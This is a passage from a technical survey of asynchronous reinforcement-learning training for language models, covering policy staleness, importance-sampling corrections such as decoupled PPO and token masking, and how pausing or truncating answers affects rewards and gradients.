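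Miles also has an optional check for a less obvious failure, in which some of the new weights never reach the generators. At the start of training, it fills the generators' memory with random numbers, sends the weights and compares the result with the trainer's copy. Any part the transfer missed still contains random numbers, so the error is easy to detect.

The coding model in *CWM* (2025) was trained with a system that can change weights between trajectories, between the steps of one trajectory, or while the model is generating a single passage of text. Different workers may update at different times. The developers accept that an answer may come from more than one version of the model so that updates never block generation, and they rely on frequent updates to keep the text reasonably on-policy.

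The pause can be noticeable for a large model. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a system that sends about 260 gigabytes of weights to six generating engines after every step. The network could carry the data to each receiving machine in about 0.7 seconds, but generation resumed 15 to 18 seconds after the transfer started. Most of that time went into gathering the weights from the training processors, converting them to the right format and loading them.

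### Systems that finish the answer first

Other systems use a single policy version for each answer. In *Laminar* (2025), a rollout worker generates a whole batch before it fetches the latest weights. A relay process on each machine keeps a copy of these weights in main memory, so a worker can load them when it is ready without making the trainer or the other workers wait. Updating all workers at once is therefore no longer a reason to interrupt answers.

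The system in *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* likewise lets each worker finish its current small batch, which avoids pausing all workers at once.

Deferring the change makes a worker wait for the longest answer in its small batch. To reduce this wait, the system predicts the length of each answer before training begins and groups prompts with similar predictions. It then orders the batches so that the trainer receives a steady supply of long and short answers. This scheduling reduced the average training iteration by 10.9%, from 238 seconds to 212.

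Answers from a single version can still be stale. The system's developers estimate the lag in training steps as

$$d\approx Q+\frac{T_{\text{save}}+T_{\text{convert}}+T_{\text{load}}+T_{\text{gen}}}{T_{\text{train}}}$$

where $Q$ is the number of training batches already waiting in the queue. The times in the numerator are for saving, converting and loading the weights and for generating a small batch, and $T_{\text{train}}$ is the time for one training step. In one run the queue was almost empty, and the lag was about 3.3 steps. Over 30 training iterations on maze problems, the policy learned about as well as it did in a synchronous system. This is a short test, and longer answers would increase $T_{\text{gen}}$ and with it the lag.

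An in-flight update reduces the staleness of the later tokens in an answer. Suppose that version 10 starts an answer, a new version arrives after each quarter of it, and the trainer is updating version 14 when it uses the answer. If the worker keeps version 10 throughout, every token has a staleness of 4. With in-flight updates, the four quarters have a staleness of 4, 3, 2 and 1, for an average of 2.5. Keeping one version does make the data simpler to describe, since a single set of weights and a matching cache produced the whole answer.

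### Earlier solutions in game-playing systems

Researchers faced the same choices when they trained agents to play video games. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in which many actors play while a central learner updates the policy. An actor loads the latest weights at the start of each "trajectory", which in IMPALA means a stretch of $n$ steps, and $n$ was 100 in the experiments with the 3D environments of DeepMind Lab. Several versions of the policy could therefore play different parts of a longer episode, so Piché and colleagues aren't quite right that IMPALA kept the weights constant for the length of an episode. *SEED RL* (Espeholt, Marinier and colleagues, 2019) moved the model from the actors to a central server. Piché and colleagues write that SEED RL could change the weights during an episode, so that different policies chose different actions within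 one trajectory.

These agents also had a counterpart to the stale cache. Many of them used recurrent networks, which carry a running summary of what they have seen, called a state, from one step to the next. *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, by Kapturowski and colleagues, studied the effect of training an agent, R2D2, on stored play whose recurrent states came from older weights. According to a summary of the paper by VITALab (2020), starting from the outdated stored state worked better overall than starting from zeros. A zero state distorted the network's outputs most at the beginning of a sequence, and the network had partly recovered by the end. A language model with a stale cache may not recover in the same way, because the old cache entries stay in use until the answer is finished, whereas a recurrent network rewrites its state at every step.

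## Training on an answer written by several versions of the model

Once an interrupted answer is complete, the trainer has to update the model on text that several policy versions wrote. REINFORCE's formula requires answers written by the version being updated. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which AReaL uses and from which GRPO takes its update rule, allows some mismatch between the version that wrote the answer and the one being updated, but it still assumes that a single earlier version wrote the whole answer.

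### What PPO assumes

PPO relies on importance sampling, a way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. If $q$ gives some probability to every token that $p$ can produce, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}[f(a)]=\sum_a q(a)\,\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}\,f(a)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}\,f(a)\right]$$

so the trainer can use samples from $q$ if it weights each one by $p(a)/q(a)$. Even synchronous training needs this correction, because PPO usually splits a batch into minibatches and takes an optimiser step on each. AReaL uses four. After the first step, the weights are no longer the ones that generated the batch.

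For each token, PPO maximises

$$\min\!\big(u_t\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(u_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the token, and $s_t$ is the prompt and the text before it. The ratio $u_t$ is the probability of $a_t$ given $s_t$ under $\pi_\theta$, the policy being trained, divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that generated the batch. The clip function limits the ratio to a range, from 0.8 to 1.2 in AReaL. If a token has a positive advantage and its probability has already risen by more than 20%, the minimum is a constant and the token has no gradient. The same happens if a token has a negative advantage and its probability has already fallen by more than 20%. Updates that would bring the ratio back toward 1 keep their gradient.

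The policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ therefore serves both as the denominator, which corrects for where the data came from, and as the centre of the range in which PPO lets the policy move. A synchronous system can use one version for both. But if version 10 wrote the first half of an answer, version 12 wrote the second half and the trainer is updating version 13, no single version is the correct denominator for the whole answer. Version 10 would also be a poor centre, since it would keep the policy close to weights that training has already improved on.

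### Proposition 1 and its proof

Fu and colleagues deal with the denominator in their Proposition 1. According to the proposition, if successive versions $\pi_\theta,\dots,\pi_{\theta+k}$ generate consecutive segments of an answer to a question $q$, the interrupted generation is equivalent to sampling the whole answer from a single behaviour policy $\pi_{\text{behav}}$.

The proof in their appendix is short. Let $S_t(q)$ be the set of states that can occur just before token $t$. A state contains all of the earlier tokens, so a state before token 5 has four answer tokens and can't also be a state before token 9. The sets for different positions therefore never overlap, and a policy can follow a different version at each position without contradicting itself:

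$$\pi_{\text{behav}}(\cdot\mid s)=\begin{cases}\pi_{\theta+j}(\cdot\mid s)&\text{if } s\in S_t(q)\text{ and token } t\text{ is in segment } j\\ \text{arbitrary}&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

At every step, this policy has the same next-token distribution as the model version that was running, so it gives every possible answer the same probability as the interrupted process does. The original notation assigns each boundary token to two versions, because neighbouring segments share it. Ending each segment just before the next one begins fixes this.

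The construction works for one answer and its switch points, but Tong, Li and Sheng (2026) point out in *Justifying Importance Sampling with Sliding Latest Policy Trajectories* that it doesn't extend to a whole batch. Suppose two answers to the same prompt begin with the same ten tokens, but the weights changed after the fifth token of one and after the five-thousandth of the other. Different versions of the model then generated the eighth token from the same state, and $\pi_{\text{behav}}$ can't equal both versions there.

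The system as a whole has a single behaviour policy, which is a mixture of the model versions. The proportions of the mixture at each state depend on how likely each version was to be running when an answer reached that state. Those probabilities depend on the system's timing, and Tong and colleagues consider them intractable. They instead give each trajectory its own behaviour policy, which makes each importance-weighted estimate unbiased, and therefore their average too. A separate policy for each trajectory is enough for training because the trainer needs only the probabilities of the tokens that were generated. The method requires the system to use every answer it starts, or at least to choose answers independently of their content.

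Tong and colleagues also argue that an answer written by several recent versions of the model probably gives a less noisy estimate than one written by a single old version, because the mixture is closer to the current policy. They present this as a conjecture in a work in progress. Their argument relies on an upper bound on the variance, and lowering that bound doesn't necessarily lower the variance.

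A retained KV cache breaks the proof's assumption that each segment is sampled from the distribution a single version would compute from the text. The assumption holds in AReaL, which recomputes the cache after every update, but not in PipelineRL, which keeps old cache entries and so samples from probabilities that no single version would give. For given switch points, the text still determines the cache, so a behaviour policy exists, but it isn't the one in Proposition 1. If the trainer later ran version 12 over the text to compute the denominator, the values would be slightly wrong, so the generator has to record the probabilities as it samples the tokens.

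### Decoupled PPO

Proposition 1 provides a denominator but not a good centre for the clipping range. Fu and colleagues therefore use decoupled PPO, an objective that Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman proposed in 2022. It uses a behaviour policy for the denominator and centres the clipping range on a separate *proximal policy*, $\pi_{\text{prox}}$.

The derivation starts from the objective that PPO would use if the proximal policy had generated the data:

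$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{prox}}}\sum_t\min\!\big(u_t^{\text{prox}}\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(u_t^{\text{prox}},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big),\qquad u_t^{\text{prox}}=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{prox}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Since the data actually came from $\pi_{\text{behav}}$, importance sampling adds a weight to each token:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{behav}}}\sum_t\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{behav}}}\min\!\big(u_t^{\text{prox}}\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(u_t^{\text{prox}},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

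When the clip has no effect, $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ cancels and leaves $\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{behav}}}\hat{A}_t$, the ordinary correction for old data. The proximal policy only determines when the policy counts as having moved too far. Hilton and colleagues used a moving average of past weights as the proximal policy. Fu and colleagues found this too resource-intensive for large models, so AReaL uses the weights from just before each training step and computes token probabilities under them when the batch arrives.

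Suppose the version that wrote a token gave it a probability of 0.20. By the start of the current training step, its probability has risen to 0.30, and after the first minibatch it is 0.33. The advantage is +1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Ordinary PPO with the old version as its centre computes a ratio of 0.33/0.20 = 1.65, which is above 1.2, so the token has no gradient. Decoupled PPO computes $u^{\text{prox}}$ = 0.33/0.30 = 1.1, which is below 1.2, so the token keeps its gradient. The token's weight is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, so it contributes 1.5 × 1.1 = 1.65 to the objective. If a later minibatch raised the probability to 0.39, $u^{\text{prox}}$ would be 1.3, and decoupled PPO would clip the token too.

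With an advantage of −1, ordinary PPO keeps the gradient, because making the token less likely would bring its probability closer to the old value. So whenever the policy has moved far from the old version, PPO blocks updates that would take it further away and allows those that bring it back. Fu and colleagues say they move the centre to avoid this pull toward older, weaker policies.

Decoupled PPO still puts no limit on the weight $\pi_{\text{prox}}/\pi_{\text{behav}}$, so a token whose probability rose from 0.01 to 0.30 would get a weight of 30. It also corrects each token separately, ignoring any change in the probability of the text before it. A full correction, which the unbiased estimates of Tong and colleagues require, would multiply the ratios of all the tokens in the answer. This product quickly becomes unmanageable. For example, if each of 20,000 tokens had a ratio of 1.001, it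 would be about 480 million.

### How AReaL limits staleness

AReaL controls staleness by limiting how many answers it starts. Before it submits a new generation request, its controller checks that

$$\left\lfloor\frac{N_r-1}{B}\right\rfloor\le i+\eta$$

where $N_r$ is the total number of trajectories so far, including the new one, $B$ the number in a training batch, $i$ the current policy version and $\eta$ the staleness limit. With $B=512$, $i=10$ and $\eta=4$, the left side may be at most 14, so the system can start 15 × 512 = 7,680 trajectories. If training began at version 0, the trainer has already used ten batches, which leaves up to five batches, or 2,560 trajectories, in progress or waiting. With $\eta=0$, the system can start only one batch per version, which is synchronous training.

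In this example, $B$ counts individual trajectories. The configuration Fu and colleagues list has 512 prompts with 16 answers each, so $B$ would be 8,192 and the same limit would allow 122,880 trajectories.

When the system reaches the limit, it holds back new prompts and lets the answers in progress continue. This avoids cutting or discarding answers, but doesn't strictly limit each answer's age. If $\eta$ is at least 1, one very long answer can stay in progress while shorter answers fill batch after batch, so its opening can become more than $\eta$ updates old. Fu and colleagues also mention filtering data by staleness, but don't explain how the filter works.

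One experiment tested how much staleness training can tolerate. A 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics for 250 steps at each of several staleness limits, with and without the decoupled objective. The table shows the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, which was 29.3 before training, and the rate at which the trainer consumed tokens.

| Staleness limit | Ordinary PPO | Decoupled PPO | Thousand tokens per second |
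|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 42.0 | – | 129 |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 269 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 | 357 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 | 357 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 | 372 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 | 382 |
| None | 34.0 | 36.9 | 397 |

The largest gap, 23.3 against 42.2 at a limit of 4, probably overstates the benefit of the decoupled objective. The ordinary PPO run at that limit appears to have collapsed. It ended below the untrained model on all four benchmarks, falling from 84.3 to 66.9 on MATH500, yet ordinary PPO scored much better at a limit of 8, with older data. At the higher limits, the decoupled objective gained between 2.9 and 5.3 points. Every run used the same random seed, and the results have no error bars. In a smaller series on eight processors, scores varied between 29.9 and 34.1 with no clear trend as the limit rose from 0 to 16, so differences of a few points may be noise.

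Even with the decoupled objective, removing the staleness limit gave 11% more throughput than a limit of 4 but lowered accuracy by 5.3 points. A limit of 2 already gave most of the speedup. *Laminar* warns that a limit that works well early in training can become inefficient or unstable later.

A system may not need a special objective at small lags. Ordinary PPO lost only 0.2 points when the lag limit was 1. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* describes a system that finishes each answer with one version of the model and uses unmodified GRPO. The system's developers measured small lags, and they don't claim that unmodified GRPO would work at the larger lags that AReaL allows.

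### Generation staleness and waiting staleness

Interruption affects only the staleness that builds up during generation. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* averages staleness over an answer's $T$ tokens and splits it at the moment when the answer is complete:

$$\bar{k}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c-v_t)}_{\text{generation}}+\underbrace{(j-c)}_{\text{waiting}}$$

Here $v_t$ is the version that wrote token $t$, $c$ is the trainer's version when the answer was finished, and $j$ is the trainer's version when it uses the answer. Suppose version 10 wrote the first half of an answer and version 12 wrote the second half. The trainer was at version 12 when the answer was finished and uses it at version 13. The generation staleness is the average of 2 and 0, which is 1. The waiting staleness is also 1, so the total is 2.

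The experiments behind this split trained Qwen3-8B with different limits on lag. Larger limits slowed early learning, most clearly at a limit of 8. In that setting, answers were finished faster than the trainer could use them, so waiting staleness grew while generation staleness stayed fairly stable. In such a system, much of the staleness comes from the queue and would remain even if no answer were interrupted.

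Data also waits longer when generation and training run on separate processors. In *KnitTrans* (2026), average staleness was about one step higher with separate processors than with shared ones under the same staleness controls, because the weights advanced by another version before the trainer used the data.

The number of versions is also an imperfect measure of how much the policy has changed. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* therefore adds a *prefix forgetting score*. After an update, the new policy computes the probabilities of the $m$ tokens already in the answer, and the score is their average change on a logarithmic scale:

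$$s_{\text{pre}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\big|\log\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{v_t}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big|$$

A score of 0.01 means that the probabilities changed by about 1% on average. An answer can span six versions and still have a low score if the updates barely changed those probabilities. The system uses the score to give generation staleness less weight when it chooses which surplus answers to discard. The score doesn't affect rewards, advantages or the training loss.

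The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with in-flight weight updates. Its developers also control staleness by the fraction of fresh tokens, meaning tokens whose staleness is below a set limit, rather than by the oldest token alone. A long answer with an old opening can therefore still count as mostly fresh.

### Correcting each token

Several recent methods correct for the version that wrote each token without a separate proximal policy. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li2SAO*, describe a system with in-flight weight updates. Like the system in *Intern-S2-Preview*, it records each token's probability under the version that wrote it. The trainer later computes

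$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{r,v_t}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_{r,v_t}$ is the generating policy at version $v_t$. The denominator changes whenever the version does, so the trainer never needs one old policy for the whole answer. If $\rho_t$ lies outside a set range, the trainer masks the token, which means that it gets no gradient whatever the sign of its advantage.

The three rules give different gradients for the example token, whose probability rose from 0.20 to 0.30 and then to 0.33. The table shows the factor that multiplies $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, with an allowed range of 0.8 to 1.2 in each case.

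| Rule | Advantage +1 | Advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO centred on the old version | 0 | −1.65 |
| Decoupled PPO | +1.65 | −1.65 |
| Masking | 0 | 0 |

Masking avoids both the large weights of decoupled PPO and ordinary PPO's pull toward old versions, but it loses more of the training signal. Bai and colleagues' experiments mainly compare ways of estimating the advantage, so they don't show how much the version records and the masking each contribute. Bai and colleagues note that GRPO adds to staleness because answers that finish early must wait for the slowest in their group.

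Even when the versions match, the ratio may not be 1. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, split its logarithm into two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}}{\mu}=\underbrace{(\log\pi_{\text{now}}-\log\pi_{\text{then}})}_{\text{weight updates}}+\underbrace{(\log\pi_{\text{then}}-\log\mu)}_{\text{different software}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution the generator sampled from, and $\pi_{\text{then}}$ is the distribution the trainer's software computes with the same weights. The two can differ because of rounding, or because the generator and trainer send a token to different experts within the model.

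Their method, staleness-adaptive trust regions (SAT), tightens the clipping range only for the tokens with the largest mismatch. It finds the 90th percentile $q$ of $|\log r|$ in the batch, where $r$ is the importance ratio. For a token with a mismatch $u=|\log r|$ above $q$, it multiplies the allowed movement away from 1 by

$$\psi=\frac{1}{1+(u/q)^2}$$

If $q$ is 0.05 and a token's log-ratio is +0.10, then $\psi$ is 0.2 and the upper limit falls from 1.20 to 1.04. The token's ratio is about 1.105, so SAT clips it if its advantage is positive, whereas ordinary PPO would not. If its advantage is negative, the token keeps its gradient because the update would move the ratio back toward 1.

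Yang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model, sending new weights to the generators either after every training step or after every eight steps. At the longer interval, plain GRPO and GSPO both eventually collapsed. The best SAT run scored 35.8 on AIME 2024 at the short interval and 34.8 at the long one. The corresponding run without SAT scored 34.0 and 33.1. Both used routing replay, which makes the trainer use the same experts as the generator. SAT itself added less than two points, measured at each run's best checkpoint. The experiments varied the age of the data and did not test interruption directly.

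The best runs also used GSPO, which averages the log-ratios over the whole answer and gives every token the same ratio. In a mixed-version answer, a fresh ending can therefore offset a stale opening. If the average is out of range, clipping can remove the gradient for the entire answer, whereas methods with a separate ratio for each token can clip the opening and still train on the rest.

In *BAPO*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that as their data became staler, PPO-style clipping removed more tokens from the update, and the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell faster. Tokens with extreme ratios tended to have low probabilities, so the usual clipping range excluded many unlikely tokens that appeared in successful answers. Training would need to reinforce those tokens to keep the policy exploring. Tokens from unsuccessful answers already dominated the update,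 partly because the model wrote longer answers to hard problems.

For each batch, BAPO raises the upper limit of the range to let in more tokens with positive advantages and raises the lower limit to exclude more with negative advantages. It stops when tokens with positive advantages supply a chosen share of the loss. Xi and colleagues report fast, stable training in several off-policy settings, including partial rollouts. Their algorithm assumes one rollout policy for each batch, so using it on resumed answers would require a recorded probability for each token, as in Li2SAO.

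### Weaker learning from early tokens

All of these corrections apply after the scorer has graded the answer. In AReaL's experiments, a correct answer gets +5 and an incorrect one −5. Clipping a token in the answer's opening removes that token's term from the update without changing the score or the advantage.

Masking is more likely to remove early tokens from the objective because the policy has usually been updated more times since it wrote them. If three versions of the model write a 20,000-token answer in segments of 8,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens, and masking removes 10%, 5% and 1% of them, the answer loses 1,240 tokens, or 6.2%, and 800 of these are in the first segment. The opening then gets less credit for a correct answer, or less blame for a wrong one, than it would with fresh data. Li2SAO's objective divides by the total number of tokens the model wrote, including the masked ones,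 so the remaining tokens don't gain weight to compensate.

Masking a token can at most remove its contribution, whereas scoring a cut-off answer as zero can turn a positive advantage negative. With ordinary clipping, some of the lost signal would also have been redundant, because PPO clips a token with a positive advantage only when its probability has already risen above the clipping range. By then, training on other answers may already have produced much of the same update.

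Interruption can weaken the signal compared with synchronous training, where the whole answer has almost no staleness and its early tokens are rarely out of range. But an asynchronous system that let the old version finish would probably lose more tokens to clipping or masking than one that switched to the new weights partway through, because the ending would be stale too.

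## Why a fully restored pause does not lower the reward

Clipping and masking change how much each token counts after an answer is scored, but they don't determine whether a pause lowers the score itself. In text-only tasks, a fully restored pause does not lower the score because of how training systems define the state and the reward.

### The argument for text-only tasks

Fu and colleagues define the state as the question followed by the tokens generated so far, and it changes only when a new token is added to the end. The basic reward in *Kimi k1.5* depends on the problem, the policy's final answer and the reference answer. Neither definition includes the time of day or how many times the system stopped.

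Let $h$ be the prompt and the tokens already in place, and $z$ a possible continuation. The expected reward from that point is

$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid h]=\sum_z\pi(z\mid h)\,R(hz)$$

A pause that restores $h$ adds no tokens. If the weights are also unchanged, the policy gives every continuation the same probability as before, and the scorer gives every finished text $hz$ the same reward. The pause therefore leaves the expected reward unchanged, so the lost reward $\Delta(h)$ is zero. The resumed answer may still differ from the one the policy would have generated without the pause, because the policy samples its tokens.

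A pause of this kind is a *hidden interruption*. It changes neither what the policy sees, nor how the scorer judges the trajectory, nor whether the trainer uses it. The argument needs four assumptions:

- **The system restores the exact prefix.** The system in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) writes every token to a log as soon as the policy generates it. When another job needs the processors, it also saves the KV cache. If the hardware fails and the cache is lost, the system rebuilds it from the logged tokens.
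- **Elapsed time has no cost.** A scorer that checks a mathematical result gives the same verdict after a pause of a second or a day. A reward that fell with waiting time would not.
- **The remaining length allowance stays the same.** If an answer may have 16,000 tokens and the system pauses it at 10,000, the policy must still have 6,000 left. With fewer, it might not reach a result.
- **The pause doesn't affect whether the trainer uses the answer.** This fails in *INTELLECT-3* (2025), for example, where the system discards answers that too many policy versions have helped to write.

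*RLBoost* (2025) is a rare test of pauses without weight updates. The system generates answers on cheap cloud processors that the provider can take back at any time. When that happens, the system sends the prompt and partial answer to another machine, which runs prefill and continues generating. Only machines with the latest weights receive answers, and training is synchronous, so one policy version generates the whole answer.

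The developers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems while machines joined and left according to a real availability record. Its reward curve closely matched that of verl, which ran on reserved machines. The developers attribute the small differences at individual steps to random sampling and to generation software that doesn't always compute identical results.

The curves are consistent with the argument but would not reveal a small effect, because they average over all answers. If the system moved 5% of the answers and their success rate fell by ten percentage points, the average would fall by only half a percentage point.

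### Separating the pause from the weight update

Most systems that interrupt answers for training change the weights during the pause, which can change the expected reward. Suppose a partial answer has a 0.50 chance of success if the old weights finish it and 0.56 if the new weights do. Pausing and resuming under the old weights leaves the chance at 0.50, so the increase of 0.06 under the new weights comes entirely from the update. Here $\Delta(h)$ is −0.06, and the negative sign indicates a gain.

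An update can also make a prefix less likely to succeed, even if it improves the policy on average. If the chance of success fell from 0.50 to 0.47, the interruption would lower the expected reward even though the system had restored every token. A comparison between AReaL and synchronous training can't separate these effects, because the two differ in their pauses, updates and data staleness. RLBoost comes closer because it moves the rollout to another machine without changing the weights.

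Reusing a KV cache from the old weights adds a third effect. If the new weights would succeed 56% of the time with a recomputed cache but 55% with the old one, the one-point drop comes from the incomplete restoration. Piché and colleagues measured how far an old cache shifts the policy's token probabilities, but a small shift alone doesn't determine how the reward changes.

Tokens from before the update share in the credit for what comes after it, because every token in an answer usually gets the same advantage. *PS-PPO* (2026) describes this as a "broadcast" advantage, equal to the reward minus a baseline for the prompt. With a baseline of 0.50, a correct answer has an advantage of +0.50 and a wrong one −0.50. If the old weights finish the answer, the average is zero. If the new weights finish it, the average is

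$$0.56\times0.50-0.44\times0.50=+0.06$$

The old tokens receive this extra credit even though they haven't changed. This is partly reasonable, because a prefix has a higher expected reward when a better policy finishes it, but it can distort comparisons with answers that ended before the update. Suppose half the answers in a group are short and were finished by the old weights, with a success rate of 0.50, and half are long and were finished by the new weights, with a success rate of 0.56. The baseline is 0.53, so the average advantage is +0.03 for the long answers and −0.03 for the short ones. Training would then slightly favour answers long enough to be interrupted.

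The example probably overstates this effect. AReaL's 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 29.3 to 42.2 on AIME 2024 in 250 training steps, or about 0.05 percentage points per step. At that rate, a gain of six points would take more than 100 updates, but most interrupted answers span only a few updates. Individual prefixes can gain or lose more than the average.

### The same reward can produce a different gradient

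The reward is only one part of what an answer contributes to training. For token $y_t$, the contribution is roughly

$$w_t\,\hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $w_t$ is the weight from the importance ratio and any clipping. An interruption can leave the text and its reward unchanged and still alter each of these factors.

The weight $w_t$ depends on which version wrote the token. In the earlier example, a token's probability rose from 0.20 to 0.30 and then to 0.33, and ordinary PPO clipped the token because the old version had written it. If the new version had written it, the ratio would be 1.1 and the token would keep its gradient, even if the two answers were identical.

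The advantage depends on the other answers in the group. A correct answer has an unscaled advantage of +0.50 if the group's average reward is 0.50, but only +0.40 if newer weights finish the other answers and raise the average to 0.60. The last factor, the gradient of the log-probability, depends on the weights at the time of the update. A pause can postpone an answer to a later update, when the weights are different.

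Kimi k1.5's update rule also has a part that doesn't involve the reward. For each answer $y$, including its reasoning, the gradient is

$$(r-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\frac{\tau}{2}\nabla_\theta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_i}(y\mid x)}\right)^2$$

Here $r$ is the answer's reward, $\bar r$ is the average reward for the problem, $\theta_i$ is the weights at the start of iteration $i$, and $\tau$ is the strength of the second term, which keeps the answer's probability close to its value under $\theta_i$. If a pause moves an answer from iteration 10 to iteration 12, the reference weights change from $\theta_{10}$ to $\theta_{12}$, regardless of the reward.

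These differences affect how much the policy learns from an answer, but they need not lower the reward. They disappear if the weights don't change during the pause and the answer is batched with the same other answers as it would have been without the pause. The gradient for a given text is then identical, apart from rounding.

### Termination and truncation

Researchers who train agents in games and robot simulations have long had to decide how to value an unfinished episode. An episode *terminates* when the task ends, such as when a robot falls. It is *truncated* when something outside the task stops it, such as a time limit.

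Gym, a widely used library of training environments, once reported both events with a single signal, "done". Version 0.26 replaced it with separate signals, as the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains. The difference matters to algorithms that learn a *value function* $\hat v(s)$, an estimate of the future reward from state $s$. They can use this estimate in place of rewards they haven't yet observed, which is called *bootstrapping*. The Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* gives the corrected learning target, in slightly different notation, as

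$$y=r+(1-\text{terminated})\,\gamma\,\hat v(s')$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards. Older code had "done" in place of "terminated", so it counted the future as zero after a time limit too.

Suppose a system stops an answer at 8,000 tokens, before it has earned any reward, and the answer would have a 0.60 chance of success if it continued. With no discount, the target is 0 if the learner treats the stop as a termination and 0.60 if it treats it as a truncation. If the learner's previous estimate was 0.55, treating the stop as a termination gives an advantage of −0.55, much worse than expected, while treating it as a truncation gives +0.05, slightly better than expected.

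In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argue that how to handle a time limit depends on whether it is part of the task. If it is, there are no rewards after the limit, and the agent's input should include the time left. If the limit is only there to make training more varied, the learner should bootstrap from the estimated value of the last state. They extend bootstrapping to any early stop that the environment doesn't cause.

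One of their experiments used a grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20. Each move cost 1, and an episode ended after three steps or at a goal. An agent that treated the time limit as a termination learned to head for the closer goal. An agent that bootstrapped at the time limit instead learned to head for the goal worth 50, which is the best policy when time is unlimited.

Their formula for the first agent shows why. From a cell not next to a goal, a move reaches the time limit in one third of cases, so the agent counts the later reward only two thirds of the time. With a discount of 0.99, the estimated value of heading for the larger goal is:

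| Moves to the larger goal | Time limit as termination | Bootstrapping at the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 44.6 |

Suppose an agent is four moves from the larger goal and one move from the smaller, which is worth 19 after the penalty for moving. The first agent estimates that heading for the larger goal is worth 12, so it takes the smaller one, while the second estimates 44.6 and heads for the larger. Treating an outside limit as the end of the task therefore favours rewards that arrive before the limit, much as giving unfinished answers zero reward favours short answers.

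Pardo and colleagues found the same advantage in a harder task, making a simulated one-legged robot hop. After training on episodes of only 200 steps, an agent with bootstrapping could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. When the limit was part of the task and the agent could see the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. That was the best move under a real limit, but the robot would have fallen if the episode had continued.

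### Waiting for the reward or estimating it

The token budget of a single iteration is external to the task, since the system could let the answer continue. The maximum length of a whole answer, however, may be part of the task if users will face the same maximum. In the training described in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), an answer that exceeds the maximum gets an accuracy reward of zero and therefore a negative advantage, which the developers warn may introduce bias.

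Systems that pause and resume answers don't need to estimate the missing reward, because the policy finishes the answer and the scorer grades it. In the example of a 0.60 chance, the completed answers earn 1 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest, so the average reward is 0.60. A perfect value function would give the same average without waiting for the answers to finish, but any error in its estimate would cause an error in the advantage.

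*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, describes a system that makes this estimate. It stops answers after 8,000 new tokens, trains on those tokens at once, and resumes the answers in the next step, up to a maximum of 24,000. For each token it computes

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

which is the change in expected reward. A token's advantage is the sum of its own $\delta$ and those of later tokens, each multiplied by another factor of 0.95 for every token of distance, since the discount $\gamma$ is 1. At the stopping point, the developers assume that the next state is worth as much as the current one, because one token rarely changes much. The last $\delta$ is then zero.

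If the system instead counted the future as zero, the last $\delta$ would be −0.60 for a state worth 0.60. This error would lower the advantage of a token 20 places earlier by about 0.21, but would barely affect a token 100 places earlier. With a broadcast advantage, a score of zero would affect all 8,000 tokens equally.

The value model learns only from finished answers and their actual rewards, so its estimates don't become its training targets. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 62 on AIME 2024, and the developers report that the method matched ordinary PPO in 60% less time. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the estimate at the stopping point, because the method also changes how it batches answers and which tokens it trains on.

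Many language-model systems have no value function to bootstrap from. GRPO uses the group average instead. The Kimi Team left out a value network partly because it might penalise a wrong step from which the policy later recovers, and they wanted the policy to learn from such recoveries. Without a value function, a system can't estimate the reward of an unfinished answer from its last state, so the policy has to finish the answer before the opening can be credited with the result.

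## When interrupted answers are dropped, restarted, cut off or penalised

Pausing an answer doesn't lower its expected reward if its state is fully restored, but training systems don't let every answer finish. They discard some answers and restart others from the beginning. They stop others permanently and either leave the partial answer out of training or give it a score.

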